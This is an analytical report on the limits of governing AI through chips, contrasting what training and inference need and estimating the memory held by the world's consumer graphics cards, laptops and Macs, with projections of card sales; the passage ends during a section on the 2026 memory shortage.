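# Consumer AI chips already in use and the limits of governing AI through hardware

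## What a chip does when a model is trained and when it is run

Hardware governance of artificial intelligence is the use of rules about computer chips to influence who can build and use AI systems. People in the field often call it compute governance, where "compute" means computing power. The best-known example is the series of export controls the United States has applied to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. Under other proposals, governments would register large chip purchases or monitor data centres, and some would have manufacturers build in functions that report on or restrict a chip's use. Most of these ideas were developed for data centres, where companies train the largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. Running a finished model takes much less computing power. A single gaming card can be enough, and well over a hundred million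 such cards are already privately owned.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The weights contain everything the model has learned. The input is text split into tokens, which range from a few characters to a whole word, and the output is a prediction of the next token.

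Training sets the model's weights, which start at random values. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, works out what small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this long phase pre-training. They usually follow it with fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of data, which teaches the model to follow instructions or do a particular job well. Fine-tuning needs far less computation than pre-training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

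Inference means running a trained model without changing its weights. The model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next token from the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do this without the developer's knowledge. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the weights.

The usual unit of work for both training and running a model is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, much as a car's speed is measured in kilometres per hour.

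### What each asks of the hardware

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest figure it gives for any training run. In a separate estimate, it found that the training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre AI chip, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. A hundred thousand H100s would need about a hundred days to do this work. The two estimates are roughly consistent, since together they imply that each chip averaged 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a little over half of the top speed in 16-bit arithmetic that *Memory*, an online teaching chapter, lists for the H100.

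Larger runs have very probably taken place since, but developers publish little about them, so the figures come from outsiders. A reader commenting on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* assumed that a leading company could devote about 300 megawatts, or 200,000 H100s, to one run in late 2025. Three months at 40% of full speed would then yield 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the commenter thought was about right for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, uses the same number. Neither estimate is based on anything Anthropic has disclosed, but the figure is plausible given the fivefold annual growth in training compute for frontier language models reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, even a figure marked "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three in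 either direction, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. Grok 4 is the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure. The forum estimates for Claude Mythos are more than twice as high, but the true record for 2026 is unknown.

For comparison, Qwen2.5 72B is an open-weight model with 72 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. It was released in 2024, but a model's age doesn't affect how much memory it needs. It is mid-sized, as models range from a few billion weights to several hundred billion or more. To produce one token, a chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. This takes two FLOP per weight, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An answer of a thousand tokens, or about 750 English words, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took more than three trillion times as much.

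An H100 could do the arithmetic for that answer in about a seventh of a second, but in practice it takes much longer because of memory. The weights have to be stored close to the processor, in memory that is called VRAM on a graphics card. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, Qwen2.5 72B takes up 144 gigabytes. People who run models at home usually use quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits but lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 36 gigabytes, which fits on two 24-gigabyte gaming cards with a little room left.

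The chip must read all 36 gigabytes of the model's weights for every new token, and its memory bandwidth is how fast it can read them. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Reading the weights once takes about 11 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.15 milliseconds. The processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data, and the thousand-token answer takes about 11 seconds.

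Data centres avoid much of the memory bandwidth limit by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each of them. Training also processes long stretches of text together, so its speed depends mainly on arithmetic. A card at home serves only one user, and most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. That would make a cloud business unprofitable, but it matters little to someone who bought the card for games. Bandwidth still limits data centres too, and Epoch AI uses the total bandwidth of the AI chips shipped as a rough measure of the world's capacity to serve models.

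The links between chips matter more for training a model than for running it. In training, thousands of chips each work out part of the change to the weights and must combine their results before the next step, so slow links hold up the whole system. A model that fits on one chip can run without any links. The largest open-weight models fall in between because running them takes several linked chips. Another commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* put Kimi K2, a Chinese model, at 550 to 600 gigabytes even after quantization, which is about what a server with eight H100s can hold.

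| | Training Grok 4 | Writing 1,000 tokens with Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Total arithmetic | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Memory | spread over thousands of chips | 36 GB at 4 bits per weight, 144 GB at 16 |
| What sets the pace | arithmetic and links | memory bandwidth |
| Links between chips | fast links throughout | none, if the weights fit on one chip |
| Time | about 100 days on 100,000 H100s | about 11 seconds on one H100 |

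The table shows one answer for one user. Across all users of a popular service, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that cumulative inference can exceed training by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts the training of Qwen2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much computation as the model needs to generate 55 trillion tokens. A hundred million users would reach that total after 550,000 tokens each, while one person running one H100 nonstop would need almost 19,000 years. Total inference can therefore be enormous while no private user's share is large enough for an authority to notice.

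Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The unit usually counts only arithmetic, so it suits questions about training better than questions about use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index from November 2026 that also counts memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing power grew 2.6 times. Comparisons that include gaming cards need even more care, because these cards have a lot of computing power for their price but little memory.

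### Why governments took an interest in chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the case for governing AI through chips. Large-scale training can be detected, sellers and states can withhold chips, computing power can be measured, and the supply chain runs through very few firms. Training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours, which, spread over a hundred days, is a steady draw of about 125 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 125,000 American homes. Any electricity company would notice that load, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation.

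Compute can be measured, so lawmakers can write thresholds into statutes, and several laws attach duties to models whose training exceeds a set number of FLOP. The concentration of supply may matter most. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes a supply chain in which the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three firms make most of their high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest features. A government with influence over these few companies can affect the world's supply.

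Even so, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. Ansari observes that export controls depend on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries and stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Still, Epoch AI finds that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China, against 72% in the United States. These shares don't show how much of the gap the controls caused, but a country can evidently be short of chips.

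Model weights are harder to control than chips once copies are circulating. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than its central estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. At 4 bits per weight, the model is a file of about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Copying it uses negligible electricity. Anyone who shares the file keeps their own copy, so one holder's refusal to share achieves nothing while another is willing, and nobody can say how many copies exist. Every holder is a possible supplier, whereas the supply of chips depends on a few factories.

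This does not apply to weights that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company can refuse customers and monitor their requests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* called restricting access to trained models "much more difficult" than restricting access to chips. That understates the difficulty for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

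### Making, obtaining and running a model

Controls can apply when someone makes a model, obtains its weights, or runs it. Hardware controls are strongest when a company is making a frontier model, because that takes many good chips in well-connected data centres for months. Obtaining the weights depends little on hardware. It depends on whether the developer publishes them, how well it guards them against theft, and which websites will host them. Running the model takes a machine with enough memory. Fine-tuning changes the model, as making one does, but its hardware needs are much closer to those of running one, and beyond the hardware it too requires only a copy of the weights.

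A control may therefore limit the training of models effectively without affecting the people who run them. Restrictions on training chips affect which models are created, when, and by whom. But once any developer publishes a model, people who could never have trained it can run it the same day. Which hardware controls still constrain people who run models? Here, a control constrains someone only if it prevents them from running a model they would otherwise have run, or makes running it slower or noticeably more expensive.

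Hardware controls may still limit how some trained models are used. Running Kimi K2 at full speed takes a server's worth of memory, so controls on server chips may well hinder it. One copy of a mid-sized model can run on a desktop machine, but a business or criminal group that wants to run ten thousand copies needs many chips, and its purchases and electricity bills make it somewhat easier to detect. Hardware controls are least effective against a single user whose model is small enough to run on a machine they already have at home.

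### Where consumer hardware begins

In this report, a consumer accelerator is a chip sold to the public that can run AI models. It may be a gaming graphics card, a laptop's graphics processor (GPU), or a processor with a built-in GPU. Processors with a built-in GPU often have unified memory, a single pool that the processor and GPU share, as in Apple's Macs. A data-centre AI chip, such as the H100, is an accelerator sold for servers, with faster memory and fast links to other chips.

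Data-centre and consumer chips differ in degree, and no physical feature cleanly separates them. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs descend from its graphics chips, as Epoch AI notes, and both do the same sort of arithmetic. According to SemiAnalysis, the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and its successor, the B200, has 180 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. A good gaming card has 24 gigabytes and about one terabyte per second. Workstation cards for engineers and film studios fall in between. They have far more memory than gaming cards, and private individuals can buy them. Some firms put gaming cards in server racks, and hobbyists may own second-hand server chips.

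Where to draw the boundary is therefore a choice that affects the results. An analyst can draw it by arithmetic speed, as export rules largely do, by memory, which determines what a chip can run, or by the market in which the chip is sold. Epoch AI's count of roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 is clearly too small to include gaming cards, so treating it as the world's whole capacity to run models would leave out most of the machines. Drawing the line by market suits a question about controls, because sales controls work through sellers, and anyone can buy a consumer chip from a shop. The drawback is that this definition includes many weak cards. An old card with 2 gigabytes of memory counts as a consumer accelerator but can run only the smallest models, so the number of cards is a poor measure of capacity unless their memory is also counted.

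## Counting the consumer GPU memory in use

No organisation appears to publish a figure for the total memory of the world's consumer accelerators, so an analyst has to estimate it. Most of the data comes from two public sources. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm that follows graphics hardware, reports how many cards manufacturers ship each quarter. Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, reports each month what hardware its customers have. Neither collects its data to measure AI capacity. The averages, totals and ranges below are this report's own calculations unless attributed to a source.

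There are two ways to estimate the consumer GPU memory in use. The installed-base method multiplies the number of units in use by the average memory per unit. The shipments method takes the number of units sold each year, subtracts those no longer in use, multiplies the remainder by the typical memory of that year's cards, and adds up the years. The installed-base method is quicker, and the shipments method is a good check on it.

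### Choosing what to count

Desktop graphics cards belong in the count because they have fast memory and their owners can run any software on them. Laptop GPUs also belong, but on a separate line, because they usually have less memory and the sales data for them are poorer. Computers with unified memory, mainly Macs, need a third line. The most expensive Macs read memory nearly as fast as a good gaming card, while the cheapest read it only a little faster than an ordinary PC.

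The estimate leaves out game consoles and phones. Consoles have plenty of fast memory (a PlayStation 5 has 16 gigabytes), but their makers allow only approved software, so owners can't simply load a model. There are billions of phones, but each has only a few gigabytes available for a model. Someone studying small models on phones would need a different count.

The count depends most on whether it includes the small GPUs built into ordinary PC processors, which borrow the computer's main memory. Jon Peddie Research includes these integrated GPUs in its widest total. A release reprinted as I-Connect007's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025) forecasts an installed base of 2,995 million GPUs in 2029. The release expects only 25% of PCs to have a separate, or discrete, GPU, so the total should not be read as a count of gaming cards. In 2021 the firm forecast 3,249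 million for 2025, according to TechPowerUp's *Jon Peddie Research*, so the newer forecast is lower even though it is for four years later.

Multiplying three billion GPUs by 10 gigabytes gives 30 billion gigabytes, roughly seventeen times the estimate for desktop cards below. Much of that memory exists as main memory in ordinary PCs, and a PC with 16 gigabytes can hold a model of perhaps 10 gigabytes. But the processor reads main memory at about a tenth of the speed of a good gaming card, so the model generates text correspondingly slowly. The estimate therefore excludes PCs without a discrete GPU.

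### Desktop cards in use

A quick installed-base estimate multiplies the number of cards in use by their average memory. I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (2026) gives Jon Peddie Research's figure of 172 million desktop cards (add-in boards) in use. TweakTown's *Half of all PC gamers now have GPUs with more than 8GB* (2026) reports that 49.95% of the gamers in Valve's April 2026 survey had more than 8 gigabytes and 23.51% had 16, which suggests an average near 10. The product is about 1.7 billion gigabytes. That total holds up fairly well, but partly by luck, because both inputs have problems.

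The 172 million is a forecast for the end of 2029, and the firm revises its forecasts often. In December 2024 it expected 119 million cards by the end of 2028 (I-Connect007, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24*, 2024). A year later, Peddie (2025) expected 152 million by the end of 2029, and within three months the firm had raised that forecast to 172 million. The latest public figure, in Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, is 193 million by the end of 2030. The firm's next release did not give the installed base, which now appears only in a $3,000 report.

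A forecast of cards in use can still yield a current count, because it implies how long cards stay in use. *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026) puts 2025 shipments at 44.8 million. The forecast of 193 million cards in use came with an expected decline in shipments of 2.5% a year, which would put sales from 2026 to 2030 at about 208 million. The forecast therefore equals about the last 4.7 years of those sales. Adding up the yearly sales listed below for the 4.7 years to the end of September 2026 gives roughly 180 million cards in use.

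That is the middle estimate. About 150 million cards are in use if they last only four years, and about 230 million if every card sold since the start of 2021 is still in use. Both assumptions are a little extreme, so they work as low and high cases.

### Memory per card

The average memory has to come from the Steam survey, whose memory figures swung widely in 2026. In August 2025, 6.8% of surveyed machines had 16 gigabytes of VRAM, according to TechRadar (2026). By July 2026 the share was 25.9%, and tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) noted that 16 gigabytes had overtaken 8 as the most common size. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) reports that the share fell to 17.07% in November, when 8 gigabytes was again the most common at 35.01%. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, wrote that the latest swings looked more like a sampling error or a change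 in detection.

Sales figures can help test these shares. Among 180 million cards, the rise from 6.8% to 25.9% would mean about 34 million more cards with 16 gigabytes. Manufacturers shipped about 47 million desktop cards of all sizes in the four quarters to June 2026. Nearly three-quarters of those would need to have had 16 gigabytes, although two of the most popular new models, Nvidia's RTX 5060 and RTX 5070, have 8 and 12. The November share fits the sales figures better, since it requires fewer than a third of the cards sold since August 2025 to have 16 gigabytes.

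The most likely explanation for the July figure is that the survey counted memory that isn't on graphics cards. In February 2026 Valve admitted misreporting the VRAM of some cards. It also said that in machines with more than one display adapter it would report the adapter with the most memory, according to Tom's Hardware. A laptop with an 8-gigabyte discrete GPU and an integrated GPU that can borrow 16 may therefore have been counted in the 16-gigabyte class. HotHardware suspected this in the summer, because the most common card available with 16 gigabytes, the RTX 5060 Ti, had a share of only 2.4%, and some of those cards have 8. The July table's 64-gigabyte class also grew by half a percentage point in a month, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026), even though no gaming card has that much memory.

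The survey's sample is a separate problem. Participation is voluntary, and Club386's *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* asked Valve to disclose the size of each monthly sample. TechSpot reported that the RTX 5070's share jumped from 2.87% to nearly 10% in February 2026, and The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reported that it was back to 2.86% by April. A seven-point rise across 180 million cards would be about 12.6 million cards, more than the whole industry ships in a quarter. Anyone using the survey should compare several months and reject any month with changes too large for sales to explain.

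The middle estimate uses November's shares, which are the most believable of the recent ones. HardverFokusz.hu reports that 35.01% of machines had 8 gigabytes, 20.81% had 12, 17.07% had 16 and 2.32% had 24. Weighted by share, these sizes add up to 8.6 gigabytes. The remaining 24.8% of machines had other amounts, mostly small. In Valve's January 2026 table, machines with 6 gigabytes or less averaged 3.4 gigabytes, and a few other machines had 10. Assuming an average of 5 gigabytes for the remainder adds 1.2, which brings the average for all machines to 9.8 gigabytes.

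The high case uses about 12 gigabytes, the average from July's Steam survey shares taken at face value. The low case uses 8 because Steam's customers are gamers, and the cards in office computers tend to be older and have less memory. The survey also covers laptops and integrated GPUs, which partly offsets this bias because desktop gaming cards alone probably average more than the survey as a whole.

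### Adding laptops and unified memory

Jon Peddie Research's public releases don't count discrete laptop GPUs separately, but the figures allow a rough estimate. PC makers bought 65 million processors in the third quarter of 2025. If 25% of PCs have a discrete GPU, as the firm expects over the following five years, that makes about 16 million discrete GPUs. Subtracting the 12 million desktop cards leaves about 4 million laptop GPUs, or about 17 million a year. At the same 4.7-year life, about 80 million are in use. This is probably an underestimate, because many desktop cards are upgrades to old PCs and shouldn't be subtracted from the GPUs in new ones. Laptop GPUs commonly have 6 or 8 gigabytes, and the middle case uses 7.

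The estimate for unified-memory machines is the least certain. Macs made up only 2.02% of the machines in Steam's November 2025 survey (Valve, 2025), so the survey can't be used to estimate how many exist. The middle case assumes 100 million Macs with Apple's own chips, which Apple has sold since late 2020, and an average of 15 gigabytes each. It treats two-thirds of that memory as available to a model, because the operating system and other programs need the rest. All three numbers are the author's assumptions. Better data on Macs would improve the total more than better data on any other input.

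| Billion GB | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards | 1.20 (150 million × 8 GB) | 1.76 (180 million × 9.8 GB) | 2.76 (230 million × 12 GB) |
| Laptop GPUs | 0.36 (60 million × 6 GB) | 0.56 (80 million × 7 GB) | 0.96 (120 million × 8 GB) |
| Unified memory available to a model | 0.58 (80 million × 7.2 GB) | 1.00 (100 million × 10 GB) | 1.76 (130 million × 13.5 GB) |
| All three | 2.14 | 3.32 | 5.48 |

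The second decimal is there only so that the columns add up. Consumer GPUs in use hold about 3.3 billion gigabytes of memory, and probably between 2 and 5.5 billion. The low and high figures combine every low or every high assumption, and the errors are unlikely to all run the same way. Desktop cards account for a little over half of the middle total and are the best-documented part. The most defensible single number is probably 1.8 billion gigabytes, as long as it is labeled as covering desktop cards only.

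### Checking against past sales

The shipments method uses a separate average of memory per card for each year of sale, instead of a single average. Memory per card has risen with successive generations (Peddie 2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*), so a card from 2021 should count for less than one from 2026.

The sales figures are mostly public. Manufacturers shipped 11.47 million cards in the second quarter of 2021 and 12.7 million in the third, according to TechPowerUp, which suggests about 48 million for the year. For 2024, TechPowerUp gives 8.7 million for the first quarter and 9.5 million for the second. Shipments in the third quarter were 8.1 million, and a similar fourth quarter would bring the year to about 35 million. The total for 2025 is 44.8 million. In 2026, shipments were about 11.4 million in the first quarter, calculated from a 10% rise to 12.5 million in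 the second, and 11.2 million in the third. The figures for 2022 and 2023, when sales slumped after the cryptocurrency-mining boom, are the author's approximations.

The table assumes that nearly every card stays in use for its first two calendar years, and that a tenth of the original number is retired each year after that. The memory figures for the older years are rough judgements. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are better supported, because The FPS Review lists the April 2026 shares of Nvidia's desktop RTX 50 cards. Weighted by those shares, the cards average nearly 13 gigabytes, assuming half of the RTX 5060 Ti cards have 8 gigabytes and half have 16. The table uses 12 because buyers outside gaming tend to choose cheaper cards.

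| Year of sale | Cards shipped | Still in use | Memory per card | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 48 million | 60% | 7 GB | 0.20 billion GB |
| 2022 | 38 million | 70% | 8 GB | 0.21 billion GB |
| 2023 | 31 million | 80% | 9 GB | 0.22 billion GB |
| 2024 | 35 million | 90% | 10 GB | 0.32 billion GB |
| 2025 | 45 million | 100% | 12 GB | 0.54 billion GB |
| 2026, to September | 35 million | 100% | 12 GB | 0.42 billion GB |
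| Total | 232 million | 192 million cards | 10 GB on average | 1.91 billion GB |

The result is about 8% above the middle estimate, and including cards from before 2021 would raise it. If manufacturers sold around 40 million cards a year from 2016 to 2020, the same retirement rule leaves about 60 million of them in use. At about 5 gigabytes each, they add 0.3 billion gigabytes, for a total of 2.2 billion. Many cards from those years are still in use. In Valve's January 2026 table, 0.45% of machines had the GTX 1080, a card from 2016. The middle estimate of 1.8 billion gigabytes is therefore more likely too low than too high.

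Both methods use the same shipment data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Only their data on memory sizes are independent, with one method relying on the Steam survey and the other mainly on the specifications of the cards sold. The comparison does show that uncertainty about retirement matters less than one might expect. Even if every card sold since 2021 were still in use, those cards would hold only 2.2 billion gigabytes, because the cards most likely to have been retired also have the least memory.

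Shipment figures also have small inconsistencies. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports a 4% fall in desktop card shipments for the third quarter of 2026, but a week later the firm put the fall at 9.9%. The difference of roughly 0.7 million cards is trivial for an estimate of the stock, but it could mislead anyone reading a trend from a single quarter.

### Cafés, mines and drawers

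Several groups of cards are hard to count with either method. One is the cards in internet cafés, which are common in China and South Korea and where many customers share each machine. The Steam survey counted some of these machines repeatedly until Valve corrected the error in 2018. A month with many café customers can still skew the results toward the cards that cafés use. The cards are ordinary, and a café owner could run AI models on them overnight.

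Shipment totals also include cards that never went to gamers. TechPowerUp explained in 2021 that buyers put add-in boards into workstations, servers, rendering farms and mining farms as well as desktop PCs. Cryptocurrency miners bought heavily that year, and many sold their cards second-hand after Ethereum, the main currency mined on graphics cards, ended mining in September 2022. Nobody has a good count of how many mining cards were resold and remain part of the stock, or how many wore out or were scrapped.

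Some working cards sit unused. When gamers upgrade, they may give the old card to a friend, sell it online or put it in a drawer. A games publisher would not count a card in a drawer as part of the installed base, but it still matters when assessing whether people could run AI models without buying anything, because its owner can put it back into a computer in a few minutes. Counting only cards in use therefore understates what is available by an unknown amount, which is one reason to take the high case seriously.

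Cards bought for AI work bias the survey in the opposite direction. A company that runs gaming cards in server racks, or a researcher with four of them under a desk, has no reason to install Steam. These buyers prefer the models with the most memory, so the survey very likely undercounts those models in particular.

### How many cards have 16, 24 or 32 gigabytes

Total memory is a poor guide to which models people can run. Two 8-gigabyte cards in different homes can't hold a model that needs 16 gigabytes, and even in the same computer they are less convenient than a single larger card. Counting the cards above each memory size is therefore more useful for most questions about controls.

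| Memory per card | Share of machines, July 2026 | Share of machines, November 2026 | Desktop cards, using November shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB or more | 36% | about 20% | about 36 million |
| 24 GB or more | about 10% | about 3% | about 5 million |
| 32 GB or more | up to 5% | about 0.4% | about 0.7 million |

The November figures are the ones to use. The last row uses the April share of one model, the RTX 5090, which is Nvidia's only 32-gigabyte gaming card and stood at 0.41%. July's share for that row is more than ten times as high, and the difference can only come from computers with large amounts of shared memory. The middle row looks similar. July's table had 5.43% of machines at exactly 24 gigabytes, but one of the main cards of that size, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, had only 0.42% in Valve's autumn figures.

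The number of desktop cards with 16 gigabytes may well exceed 36 million. Valve calculates the share from a total that includes laptops and integrated GPUs, few of which have 16 gigabytes of dedicated memory. If they made up a quarter of the surveyed machines, the share among desktop cards would be closer to 26%, or 47 million. But the survey also leaves out office computers with small cards, and counting them would lower the share. A range of 30 to 50 million is reasonable. For cards with 24 gigabytes or more, a range of 4 to 8 million allows for buyers who never appear on Steam.

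Cards with 16 gigabytes or more are about a fifth of all cards but hold about a third of the memory. Cards with at least 24 gigabytes hold 7% of the memory. Dividing the total memory by the size of a large model would overstate how many copies the world's gaming cards could run, because billions of gigabytes are on cards too small to be of use for such a model.

### The same count for data centres

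Epoch AI counts data-centre AI chips from the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but this barely affects its total because sales have grown so quickly that the last two years account for most of the chips ever shipped. Gaming card sales haven't grown like this, and the two years to September 2026 account for only 38% of the cards shipped since 2021. An estimate of gaming cards that ignored retirements would keep counting cards that no longer exist.

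Epoch AI also had to estimate the mix of memory sizes within product lines. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, although the H200 has 76% more memory. Epoch AI modelled the changeover from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve, fitted to six pieces of public evidence, such as reports of when the H200 entered mass production. It estimated that about 2 million of the roughly 4 million chips of that generation sold outside China by October 2025 were H200s. Two million chips at 80 gigabytes and 2 million at 141 hold 0.44 billion gigabytes. The same technique would suit the RTX 5060 Ti, which comes in 8- and 16-gigabyte versions, if similar evidence were available.

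Epoch AI's count of roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 includes older and smaller ones, so an average of 90 to 100 gigabytes per chip seems fair, for a total of 1.8 to 2 billion gigabytes. As a check, Epoch AI estimates total memory bandwidth at 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, or about 3.5 terabytes per second per chip, which is close to an H100's. If each chip also had an H100's 80 gigabytes, the total would be 1.6 billion gigabytes. So data-centre AI chips and desktop gaming cards held about the same amount of memory at the end of 2025.

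Data centres have since moved well ahead. Jon Peddie Research estimates that 3.75 million data-centre GPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than in the second. Its growth rates imply that about 9 million shipped in the first nine months of the year. If each had the 180 gigabytes of Nvidia's B200, they would add 1.7 billion gigabytes, bringing the data-centre total to about 3.5 billion, excluding the chips that Google and Amazon designed and installed during 2026. If memory has kept pace with bandwidth, which Epoch AI finds growing at least fourfold a year, the total will be nearer 7 billion by the end of 2026. The middle estimate is 3.3 billion gigabytes for all consumer accelerators and 1.8 billion for desktop cards alone.

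The two stocks also differ in how the memory is divided. One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes that a single model can use through fast links. Matching that takes about 65 average gaming cards, which in practice belong to 65 different people. The 5 million desktop cards with 24 gigabytes or more hold about 0.12 billion gigabytes in total, which is 3% to 4% of the lower data-centre figure.

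## Projecting how the stock will grow

The amount of consumer GPU memory in use grows when people buy new machines and shrinks when they scrap old ones. One equation, applied a year at a time, covers both:

Next year's memory = this year's memory × share that survives + new units × memory per new unit

Desktop cards hold about 1.8 billion gigabytes of memory in late 2026. If 85% of that survives 2027 and manufacturers ship 39 million new cards with 12 gigabytes each, the total at the end of the year will be 1.8 × 0.85 + 0.039 × 12, or about 2.0 billion gigabytes.

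The equation also gives the level of sales at which the total stops growing. If 15% of the 1.8 billion gigabytes is lost each year, replacing that 0.27 billion takes 22.5 million new 12-gigabyte cards. Manufacturers shipped 44.8 million cards in 2025, so sales would have to fall by about half before the total shrank. If 20% is lost each year, replacing it takes 30 million cards, which is not far below the latest sales forecast.

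### How fast cards go out of use

Nobody appears to publish a retirement rate for gaming cards, so analysts have to infer one. Jon Peddie Research's forecast of the installed base implies that a card stays in use for about 4.7 years. If the number of cards in use stayed constant, owners would retire about 21% of them (1/4.7) each year.

The retirement rule in the shipments method gives a lower rate. Applied to cards sold since 2016, it leaves about 250 million in use. About 40 million of these, or 16%, drop out over the next year. Most are old cards with little memory, so they account for only about 13% of the total memory.

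As a rough comparison, Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of data-centre chips at three to six years, which corresponds to a retirement rate of 17% to 33% a year. Those chips run day and night, and their owners have a reason to replace them once newer chips do more work on the same electricity. A gaming card runs for a few hours a day and can move to a second owner, so it probably lasts longer. For gaming cards, 15% a year is a reasonable middle value, with 10% and 20% as limits.

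The retirement rate also depends on sales. Someone who puts off buying a new card usually keeps the old one, so high prices that cut shipments also slow retirements, and the two effects partly cancel. A projection that combines collapsing sales with fast retirement is therefore probably too low. Peddie calls the frequency of replacement the harder question about the market's future.

### Falling card sales

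Manufacturers shipped 11.2 million desktop cards in the third quarter of 2026, 6.6% fewer than a year earlier. Shipments normally rise in the third quarter, by 13.6% on average over the past ten years. If they had risen that much in 2026, manufacturers would have shipped about 3 million more cards, which would have added only 2% to the memory in use. Peddie attributes the drop to memory and component costs, and to buyers who had bought early to avoid price rises. Sales of expensive cards had jumped in the second quarter even as prices went up.

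Jon Peddie Research often makes large revisions to its sales forecast. In late 2024 the firm expected shipments to fall 6.0% a year, according to GFreeman's forum post *JPR*. A year later Peddie (2025), in *Global add-in board market*, expected a fall of only 0.7% a year. The next forecast, in GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q4’25 AIB report*, was for 5.9%. The firm then moved to 2.5% and, in November 2026, to 9.1%. The last column below applies each rate to about 35 million cards in 2024 or 44.8 million in 2025.

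| Forecast after results for | Annual change | Period | Cards in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −6.0% | 2024 to 2028 | 27 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −0.7% | 2024 to 2029 | 34 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | −5.9% | 2024 to 2028 | 27 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | −2.5% | 2025 to 2030 | 39 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −9.1% | 2025 to 2028 | 34 million |

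The percentages are easy to misread because they start from different years. The newest forecast has the steepest decline, yet it puts 2028 sales about 6 million cards higher than the −5.9% forecast did, because sales were much higher in 2025 than in 2024. Anyone using these forecasts should convert them into numbers of cards first.

An average rate also doesn't show when sales fall. Manufacturers shipped about 35 million cards in the first nine months of 2026, so the full year will roughly match 2025 even if they ship only 10 million in the last quarter. Sales would then have to fall about 14% a year in 2027 and 2028 to match the forecast.

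### The memory shortage of 2026

Graphics memory, the main memory in PCs and the high-bandwidth memory on AI chips are all types of DRAM. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together earned about 90% of DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). When these three companies move production toward data centres, they have less memory to sell to other buyers.

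Data centres can outbid other buyers of memory. TrendForce, a market research firm that tracks memory chips, estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory takes up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will take up 68% in 2027. It also expects their total capital spending to rise by half in 2027, so their spending on memory would more than double. Much of that increase comes from higher prices.

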